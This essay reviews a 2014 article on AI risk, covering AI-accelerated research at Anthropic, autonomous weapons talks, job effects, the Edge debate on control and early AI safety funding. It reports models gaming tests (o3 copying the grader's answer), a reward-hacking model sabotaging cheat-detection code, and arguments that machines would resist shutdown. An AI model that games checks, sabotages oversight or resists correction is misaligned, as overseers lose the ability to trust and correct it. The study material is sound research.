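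Diminishing returns are the best-documented reason for doubt. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the direct effect is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps to optimise an algorithm with a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the first harvest is quick but a poor guide to the next. The reply is that past industries depended on human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, whereas a company can run more copies of an AI researcher whenever it has more chips, and each new model may find improvements that earlier ones could not.

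Chips and experiments are another bottleneck. An AI that thinks ten times faster than a human researcher still has to wait for its experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on whether choosing experiments better can replace some of the computing power they use. Whitfill and Wu studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Both later joined Cunningham's team, whose paper describes their findings as inconclusive. A shortage of good training data could also slow progress, although some research suggests that better algorithms mostly help by getting more out of existing data. Revenue from more capable AI also buys more chips and data, which eases the bottleneck, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this to take effect more slowly than improvements in software.

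AI may also speed up only part of the work. If a ten-hour computing job has two five-hour halves, and AI makes one almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the other, the job still takes five hours. The gains would be large at first but stop at a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others.

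Another objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity. A system may be far better than people at mathematics and worse at judging which problem is worth solving. This is a fair complaint about the phrase "superhuman intelligence", but an intelligence explosion only requires machines that are good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter in the wider economy, and show that the narrow kind could accelerate alone. This reply defends step 5 but weakens the support for the article's next sentence, because a machine that is superb at optimising code would not necessarily be able to manipulate political leaders.

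### AI in AI research, as of late 2026

When the article came out, step 4 was speculation. By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors, and researchers were trying to measure the effect.

People's own impressions are a poor measure of whether AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, yet they believed the tools had made them faster (METR, 2025). Those tools are now long out of date, and newer models seemed to be speeding developers up, according to a progress report from February 2026 (METR, 2026).

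Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures from inside an AI laboratory. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimated that it still implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

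The same Anthropic report describes a fixed test of how much Claude can speed up a small training program. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Choosing what to work on is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude judged the model's suggestion better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. Because the test included only moments when the researchers had gone wrong, it does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

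The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's investigators spent about eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

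The doubling is a rough estimate. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only the public part of the case and have to trust METR about the rest. Anthropic had invited the investigation while preparing to sell shares to the public, though Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR takes no payment for such work.

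The 80% is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has good reason to give them more computers for experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from those extra computers. In Tadepalli's model, this brings AI's share below half. Compute for experiments is distinct from training compute, whose growth METR ruled out as the explanation.

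If METR is roughly right, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training, so doubling the overall pace through software alone requires finding better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally and the supply of experiments does not speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, and Cotra's estimate depends on the assumption about experiments, which Tadepalli questions.

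None of this amounts to Good's intelligence explosion. In the toy example, doubling the pace cuts the time for an improvement from 12 months to 6, but the next could take 3 months, 6 or 7. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic was also still adding staff and computing power, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, would have to continue without growth in either.

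They made a rough attempt to test for one in September 2026, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. By their calculation, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual gain since coding agents arrived was about 9% per point. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 4, while a 9% gain multiplies it by about 2.4. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough but was growing stronger. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, had written in a July note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

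Events have already departed from the order in the article. Good and the four authors imagined a machine that first surpassed people and then improved its own design. At Anthropic, AI systems were speeding up the design of their successors while people still chose most of the research questions.

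## The benefits, the harms and the question of control

The pace of AI progress matters because the machines might help or harm people. The article's hopeful case is that AI could magnify the intelligence behind civilisation. It does not promise an end to war, disease and poverty, but says, in The Independent's version, that this "would be high on anyone's list".

### What more intelligence could buy

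This reasoning works best where the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, as is often true of disease. Doctors cannot cure Alzheimer's disease because nobody knows how. Even with disease, knowledge may not be enough. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case occurred in 1977. A vaccine that survived tropical heat helped end the disease, as did thousands of health workers and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

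Poverty fits the argument less well. In 2014 the world's output per person was more than twenty times the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, so a lack of total output did not explain why the poorest people were poor. Economic growth had lifted hundreds of millions of people over that line, especially in China, and better machines could add to growth. But they could also leave the poorest no better off if other people owned them.

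The article's hope that AI could help eradicate war, disease and poverty is weakest for war. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that even rational leaders may fight, because each side has reasons to bluff about its strength and neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. AI might help expose a bluff or monitor a ceasefire, but it would not give either side a reason to keep its word once the balance of power had shifted.

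The article's hopeful paragraph counts only what civilisation has "to offer", but human intelligence also produced nerve gas and the hydrogen bomb. Hawking and his co-authors know this, since they later mention weapons that people cannot understand. The hopeful paragraph also treats AI as a set of tools in human hands, whereas the later warnings concern machines that act for themselves. The benefits therefore do not depend on superintelligence, and much weaker systems could deliver many of them.

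Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek imagined machines "out-inventing human researchers", among other feats, and this can now be tested in mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer measures each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needed 49. By late 2026 AI systems had settled famous problems that had been open for decades, which made AlphaEvolve's result look modest.

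Mathematics suits such systems unusually well, since a computer can check a proof in far less time than a person needs to find one. Medicine has no equally quick check. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It has saved biologists much laboratory work. But a drug company that uses it to design a medicine still has to find out whether the medicine is safe, and designing a medicine by computer does not make patients' bodies respond to it any faster.

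### Weapons that choose their own targets

Diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons, the most immediate of the article's three dangers. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard University published a report on these weapons. According to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the American government, the report cited US military assessments that by 2030 humans would be the weakest component in many systems. In the same coverage, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, said that no country was yet using such weapons but that several were developing them. States first discussed the subject in an international forum on 30 May 2013, as the British campaign group Article 36 noted in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*.

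The article's statement that the UN had advocated a treaty was only loosely true. Heyns's report to the United Nations (2013) recommended that countries impose their own moratoria and that a high-level panel work out an international policy. Heyns was an independent expert and could not commit UN members to anything. Human Rights Watch did want a ban, and in *US take lead against lethal robotic weapons* (2013) its arms director urged every country to stop any plans for "killer robots".

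No treaty on autonomous weapons existed by late 2026. States have held most of the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 parties that works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, its parties ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. Instead, they gave a group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

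Russia's argument has some merit, because those laws forbid attacks on civilians whatever weapon an army uses. Most governments at the conference replied that nobody had designed them for targeting decisions made by machines. A commander who orders a massacre can go to prison, but it is much less clear who should be held responsible if no person ordered it.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft no longer contained them. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the agreed wording supports this account.

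The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the group's figure as 130. The larger number probably includes positions that governments took elsewhere. Supporters far outnumber opponents on either count, but the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover.

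Tegmark was still campaigning on autonomous weapons in 2026. He complained that states had agreed to "just talk" for the fourteenth year, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists told the same reporter that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek were right to name such weapons as a near-term danger, but they gave no hint of how hard the treaty would be to get.

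### Wealth and dislocation

For the medium term, the authors relied on *The Second Machine Age*, in which Brynjolfsson and McAfee distinguished "bounty", the growing supply of better and cheaper goods that digital technology makes possible, from "spread", the widening gap between the people who do well from it and everyone else. *Questioning the Hype About Artificial Intelligence* presents the book as almost entirely cheerful, with machines taking over boring or dangerous jobs, whereas the 2014 article gives equal weight to "great wealth and great dislocation".

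In the best-known estimate of the time, published in 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They estimated what machines could technically do, not how many people would be out of work. The United States had more people in work in 2025 than in 2013.

Translation was an early example of how AI might disrupt work without mass redundancies. In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk for Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) pointed out that translation software matched phrases against millions of examples from human translators, and needed new ones every day as slang and current events changed. Translators' pay was falling even though the software depended on their work. Lanier blamed an economic arrangement that left the people who supplied the examples unpaid, not the algorithms.

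In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, looked for the effects of newer systems in payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. This is what one would expect if AI could do the tasks that firms give to beginners but not those that need experience.

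The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic could also explain the pattern. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firms and found a similar pattern when they left out technology companies, which makes those explanations less likely but does not rule them out. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had changed neither earnings nor hours by more than about 1%.

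Both results can be right, because a firm can stop recruiting without lowering the earnings of its existing staff, and Denmark's labour market differs from America's. Neither dataset reaches 2026, by which time AI agents could complete far longer tasks. The evidence from 2025 did not clearly show that the "great dislocation" had arrived, though young American workers may have been the first to feel it.

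### Who controls it, and whether anyone can

The article distinguishes between who controls AI in the short term and whether anyone can control it later, which is sensible as a rough guide. A translation program does more or less what its owner intends, so its effects depend on the owner. A machine that could outwit its owner would raise the different problem of whether the owner could control it at all.

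But people can lose control of even quite simple software. In August 2012 a faulty trading program cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, before its staff could work out what was wrong. The same worry has come up in talks on weapons. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. He also wants to ban any whose behaviour humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, even if a responsible government owns them.

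Who owns the machines would still matter in the long term. If engineers learned how to make a superintelligence obey, the person giving it orders might become more powerful than any government in history. Even a perfectly obedient machine could therefore create an existential risk, because that person could use it to make a tyranny permanent.

Who builds the machines also affects whether anyone can control them. A company or army that fears losing a race has less time for testing. The authors mention an "IT arms race" near the start of the article, but only as a sign of progress. They could have used it to connect their short-term question with their long-term one.

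### The step the article leaves out

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek never explain why a machine that nobody controlled would do any harm. People live beside the tides, which nobody controls. The story about the aliens makes this omission easy to miss, because readers naturally assume that the aliens have purposes of their own.

In the Science Friday discussion of *Transcendence* on 9 May, excerpts of which MIRI published, Russell compared a superintelligent machine to the genie in the lamp, who carries out each wish to the letter and never gives people what they really wanted. If someone asked a machine to end human suffering, the most effective way might be to end human life. Russell added that legislators had been trying for 300 years to write tax laws without loopholes and had not succeeded.

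The same loophole runs through the article's own list of hopes. A world without people would have no war, disease or poverty.

A superintelligent machine would probably understand what people meant, but it could understand their wishes without having been built to act on them, just as a tax lawyer may understand what a law was for while helping a client avoid it. The danger in Russell's example comes from the goal the designers gave the machine, and greater intelligence would make the machine better at reaching that goal.

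### The sceptics on Edge

Lanier's talk, which Edge published on 14 November 2014, was a response to news reports of warnings by Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The site's editor invited other scientists and writers to comment. Several thought the danger was imaginary, and not only because the machines were a long way off.

Lanier asked readers to imagine cheap, printable drones that could kill people. He argued that it would make no difference to the victims whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent the drones. In his view, the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to regulate that part. This is a good argument about drones, but it is weaker against a machine that could get people to act for it, and the article mentioned "out-manipulating human leaders".

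The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the fear confused intelligence with a desire for power. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal comes from somewhere else. Evolution gave some human males a taste for domination, but engineers have no reason to build one into a machine. A few weeks later, Pinker (2015) developed the case in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, his answer to Edge's annual question. He said an AI could sacrifice human safety to a single goal, such as gathering energy, only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions. In practice, he wrote, engineers would add safeguards as they went along, with the same common sense that went into table saws and space heaters.

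Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, treated control as an ordinary engineering problem in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. He argued that if people disliked an AI's decisions, they would change its program. He saw no reason why a machine would rewrite itself so that nobody could alter it, since it was unclear what the machine would gain.

Three days before Lanier's talk, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, another of the participants, had argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) that a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people, and that deep learning supplied neither. His company's robot vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, could find its way around a room and concentrate on dirty patches, but it did not know that humans existed. Brooks thought that with spectacular luck AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within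 thirty years, and he expected dangerous machines to take centuries.

### Russell's reply

Russell's answer, "Of Myths and Moonshine", came late in the exchange. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the hope of useful atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that experts who call something impossible, or centuries away, can be wrong within hours. However, Szilard took until 1939 to demonstrate the reaction he needed. Pinker could also reply that experts had promised nuclear-powered cars, which nobody ever sold, so history gives a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

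The main argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. Russell set aside consciousness and evil intent and considered only how well a machine's decisions achieve the objective its designers gave it. One problem is that this objective may not match human values, which are very hard to write down. Another is that a sufficiently capable machine would have reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

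Russell described the first problem mathematically. If an outcome depends on *n* variables but the objective includes only *k* of them, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

For example, suppose a program divides 100 units of electricity between a factory and some homes, and the factory makes two widgets with each unit it receives. If the objective is to make as many widgets as possible, the best plan gives the factory everything and the homes nothing, although nobody told the program to cut them off. If the designers add a term for the homes, the program might maximise 2(100 − *h*) + 20√*h*, where *h* is the number of units the homes receive. The best plan then gives the homes 25 units. If the designers mistakenly set the weight to 4 instead of 20, the homes receive 1 unit.

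The result is extreme because the factory and the homes compete for the same electricity. A modest target might also remove the program's reason to take the homes' share. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises roughly this doubt about Russell's claim. A program told to make 120 widgets needs only 60 units of electricity. But if its designers also told it to make success as certain as possible, it would have a reason to keep the other 40 units in case something broke down.

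MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) used Pinker's argument against his conclusion. If intelligence and goals are separate, a very intelligent machine need not share human goals, and it could be dangerous without a lust for power. A machine that calculated digits of pi would have a reason to acquire more computers and to stop people from switching it off. The same reasoning answers Kelly, because a machine that let people change its goal would be less likely to achieve its current one, and so would have a reason to prevent them.

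MIRI also rejected the physicist Lee Smolin's complaint that people worried about AI were relying on the steady improvement of computer chips. It cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and said that its own staff and Bostrom expected it later. They wanted work to begin early because they thought the safety problem would take decades to solve. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), MIRI praised Brooks for correcting myths about current AI but complained that he had answered the familiar panic about evil robots.

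Russell wrote that nobody needed a proof of disaster, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". Such an argument is enough to justify some research, but it does not establish how likely the disaster is. The dispute with Pinker over that likelihood is about whether engineers will notice and correct a bad objective before the machine can stop them. Pinker and Brooks relied heavily on progress being slow, and they were wrong. Within twelve years, AI systems were writing most of Anthropic's code. Pinker's point about gradual correction has held up better, since engineers have had several generations of imperfect models to learn from.

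### What trained models have done

Evidence from those models supports both sides. In June 2025 METR, the Californian evaluator, reported that OpenAI's o3 and other recent models sometimes cheated on programming tests. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, it searched the grading software for the answer the grader had already computed and submitted that. The models disavowed this kind of cheating when METR asked about it, so they had not misunderstood what people wanted. Only a test score was at stake, but they had met the letter of the objective much as Russell's genie did.

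In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested whether learning to cheat could change a model's behaviour more widely. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where they knew the tricks would work. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When they asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so.

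The researchers had set up the conditions for cheating, so the 12% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary model does such things. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those particular tasks prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model kept cheating in the tasks themselves. This is close to the kind of repair Kelly had in mind, and it worked on a model whose faults its makers could still detect.

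## The charge that little serious research was being done

In 2014 nobody had a language model that could cheat on a programming test, so research on controlling advanced AI was mostly theoretical. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek complained in the article's last paragraph that "little serious research is devoted to these issues" outside non-profit institutes, and named four as examples. The word "serious" is vague and could exclude a good deal of work that a reader might count.

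The article claimed that little serious research was being done on "these issues" without specifying which ones it meant. It had just discussed autonomous weapons, the economy and superhuman machines. The charge would have been wrong about the first two, since economists at MIT and Oxford were studying automation and the UN's expert had reported on autonomous weapons the year before. It is plausible only if it refers to keeping control of machines that surpass people, the topic at the end of the article's previous paragraph.

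### The aliens as an argument

The authors support the charge by comparing advanced AI to an alien civilisation. If superior aliens wrote to say that they would arrive in a few decades, people would prepare. The authors think a superior intelligence might come from AI on a similar timescale, yet people were hardly preparing, so they conclude that people were being careless. The comparison makes this conclusion look obvious because, in the story, the aliens are certainly coming, everyone knows roughly when, and there is something useful to do before they land.

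Nobody knew whether or when human-level AI would arrive. The leading researchers in the survey that MIRI cited against Smolin gave about even odds of it by 2050. This uncertainty weakens the comparison with alien visitors less than one might think. A government that would spend a billion pounds preparing for visitors who were certain to come should still spend roughly half a billion if the chance of their coming were 50%.

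Uncertainty about the date is a stronger objection, because people who start early may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. MIRI's technical research in 2014 put little emphasis on deep learning, the technique behind all the leading systems of 2026. The aliens in the article's analogy would also arrive all at once, whereas AI has arrived in stages, so engineers have been able to study each model's faults before building the next.

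The third assumption fits AI better than it fits aliens. Nobody on Earth could change the aliens' character before they landed, but engineers decide how to train an AI system. People can also delay building a superintelligence or decide not to build one. The article does not mention these options, and its story makes them hard to notice because the aliens come whether or not anyone wants them.

### Four institutes in the spring of 2014

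Between the article's two publications, Nick Beckstead interviewed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and was helping to set up the Cambridge centre, CSER. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, Beckstead (2014) warned that he worked for FHI and might have asked easy questions. The answers are still believable because they are unflattering about Cambridge. The Berkeley figures below come from MIRI's *2014 in review* (2015).

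| Institute | People | Money | Research on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | 12 staff, including 9 researchers | About £700,000 a year | Papers by several staff, and a book by Bostrom in press |
| MIRI, Berkeley | 1 full-time technical researcher in January, 3 by the end of April | $1.24 million in donations during 2014 | 14 technical papers and reports during 2014 |
| CSER, Cambridge | 1 part-time manager, and founders with other full-time jobs | £84,000, partly spent, and a pledge of £50,000 a year | Not yet begun |
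| Future of Life Institute, Boston area | Volunteers | Up to $100,000 a year promised by Tallinn | Not yet begun |

FHI's researchers did not all work on AI. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes a fellow who had studied whether a cosmic event could turn ordinary matter into dark matter. Ó hÉigeartaigh named six people, including himself, who had made progress on AI risks. Most of FHI's money came from two large projects, both due to end within about two years. He said that only Bostrom and one colleague, Daniel Dewey, could work almost entirely on whatever they thought most important. About eighteen months earlier, FHI had wanted to hire four applicants but could afford only one.

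MIRI's papers were mathematical and dealt directly with the problem in the article. One group of them was about how a machine could trust a more capable successor it had designed. The difficulty comes from a theorem in logic: a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that approves only successors it can prove safe may therefore be unable to approve one that reasons as powerfully as it does.

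*Corrigibility*, which MIRI released later in 2014, asked how to build a machine that lets people switch it off, but did not solve the problem. Designers might adjust the machine's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses its off button. The machine then has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to give one to the machines it builds.

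CSER was far better known than its resources suggested. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, its founders announced it before they had premises or long-term money. A large grant application to the European Research Council then narrowly failed. The founders and advisers were holding workshops and briefing policymakers, but CSER still had only one researcher in September 2015, sixteen months after the article. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) reported that it had eight by the following August.

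Two of the four institutes named in the article had not started the research it credited to them. At the other two, about nine people worked on the control of superintelligence, some of them part-time.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI. This is less than the two institutes' combined income because it counts only what they spent and, for FHI, only its work on AI. Corporate investment in AI that year was about $19 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), or about $11,000 for every dollar spent on safety.

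Asteroids are a fairer comparison than aliens, because nobody knows whether or when a large one will hit the Earth, and people can do something about it if they start early. NASA's programme for finding dangerous asteroids had a budget of $40 million in 2014, according to the agency's inspector general. That was more than twenty times what the whole world spent on superintelligence.

### What the article passed over

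The $1.75 million figure excludes mainstream computer science, where much of the work that the article ignored was being done. AI researchers had also examined the long-term question in a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The panel was asked to consider nearer-term disruptions and legal and ethical problems as well as the loss of control. But it produced only a short interim report, and its scepticism about an intelligence explosion did little to encourage others to study one.

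Horvitz, who had set up the panel, returned to the subject at the end of 2014 when he funded a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) noted that two of the study's 18 example topics were in effect about controlling superintelligence.

The most relevant paper was *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist who worked at none of the four institutes. Omohundro argued that a capable machine would try to keep itself running and gather resources, almost whatever its goal, six years before Russell and MIRI made the same argument in answer to the sceptics on Edge. The paper was serious research, but it is only a small exception to the charge because Bostrom and MIRI did much of the work that built on it.

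Software verification was a much larger field. Its researchers prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. These methods could make an AI system more reliable, but they require a specification, and Russell worried that nobody could write one for human values. In the earlier factory example, someone could prove that the program made as many widgets as possible even though it left homes without electricity.

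Machine ethics had its own conferences and textbooks by 2014. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had programmed a small robot to remind patients to take their medicine. The robot weighed the harm from a missed dose against the patient's right to refuse to decide whether to ask again or tell a doctor. The Andersons were studying how an obedient machine should behave in a narrow job. Keeping a much cleverer machine obedient is a different problem, though a solution would need some account of what people value.

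Some researchers were also starting to discuss the issue. On 6 May, five days after the Independent version appeared, Russell held a meeting in Paris alongside a large AI conference. In the radio excerpts that MIRI published, he said that senior people who had never shown concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. Nobody can check that claim, but it would help explain how a fairly common worry could produce so little research.

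### Whether the charge was fair

The charge was fair about research on controlling superintelligence. Even with Omohundro's paper and a few others like it, the field was tiny. But the article lacked a clause limiting the charge to that field, so readers could easily have thought that nobody was working on safer software or on the effects of automation either.

Many AI researchers would have accepted these facts but denied that they were a scandal. Khatchadourian found that the people who dismissed the problem tended to work in AI, where systems in 2015 could "barely guide robots to open doors". One leading researcher compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If superintelligence were centuries away, nine people might have been enough. But relying on this objection was risky even then, because nobody knew how long the research would take, and the progress described earlier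 has since badly weakened it.

A more personal objection is that the authors were praising bodies they advised or had founded. They should have disclosed this, but it does not make the charge false, because the budgets and staff lists support it independently. The field was so small that almost anyone who knew the work well would also have known the people doing it. Ó hÉigeartaigh even listed Russell's involvement in the subject among the results of FHI's efforts to raise awareness.

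That answer does not cover everything the sentence implied. The authors had their closest known ties to the two institutes that had yet to begin research, so they exaggerated where a suspicious reader would have expected them to.

### Puerto Rico, the letter and the grants

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants agreed not to repeat anyone's remarks without permission, which suited people who had so far worried only in private. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names nearly 80 people in the group photograph, including Russell and Tegmark but not Hawking or Wilczek.

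The scientific committee included all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Peter Norvig, who was Google's director of research, and Horvitz and Selman, the chairs of the sceptical 2008–09 panel. The programme covered the economy, the law and human-level AI. A session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" covered the article's boldest claim. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in that session, and Vinge joined the discussion.

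The meeting produced an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total eventually passed 8,000. The letter described two decades of progress in building systems that perceive and act, and asked for more research on making such systems reliable and useful to society. It left out the article's alien analogy and its warning that creating AI might be the last event in human history. This mildness helps explain why so many people signed. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible could agree with the whole letter, so the signatures are weak evidence that AI researchers had come to share the article's view.

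A longer document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark set out the research that the letter had in mind. It divided the technical work into four problems:

- Verification: have the engineers built the system correctly?
- Validity: have they built the right system, or does a system that meets its specification still do harm?
- Security: can attackers manipulate it?
- Control: can people correct it once it is running?

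The seL4 proof belongs under the first heading, verification, and the widget factory under the second. By including verification, Russell and Tegmark acknowledged that an established branch of computer science was relevant to their cause, which they had not done in the article.

On 15 January, Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research of the kind the letter proposed. Stop Killer Robots reported at the time that he said he had signed the letter because "AI safety is important". The gift was almost six times what the whole field had spent in 2014, and he gave it to an institute that volunteers still ran.

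In July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, which reviewers chose from nearly 300 applications. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. At Carnegie Mellon University, Manuela Veloso's group studied how AI systems could explain their decisions. Heather Roff, a political scientist, worked on keeping weapons under meaningful human control. Other teams tried to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, so that a machine might learn values that nobody could write down.

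The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under Bostrom, and smaller ones went to MIRI and to Russell's group at Berkeley. Some of the money therefore reached one of the article's authors and the institutes it had praised. This conflict of interest is less of a concern because the grants were peer reviewed and most of the projects were at universities with no connection to the article.

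According to AI Impacts, spending on AI safety roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and doubled again to $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had programmes on the subject. It attributes the first increase mainly to growth at MIRI and the arrival of researchers in industry, and links the second to the Future of Life Institute's grants.

### How much credit the article deserves

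The article may not have led to the $10 million, although Tegmark was involved at every step between the two. The group at his house had decided to make AI safety research mainstream before anyone wrote the article, so it would probably have organised a conference anyway. MIRI's two new researchers started in April, too early for the article to have influenced their hiring.

People who watched the field grow usually credited something other than the article. AI Impacts dates the growth from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) names the book and the Puerto Rico conference. Musk recommended the book on Twitter and already knew DeepMind's work as an early investor.

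MIRI's review of 2014 comes closest to crediting the article. It says public outreach "massively increased" that year, and names Hawking and Musk as the prominent figures who brought the subject to the media's attention. But the review does not mention the article, and Hawking made other statements in 2014.

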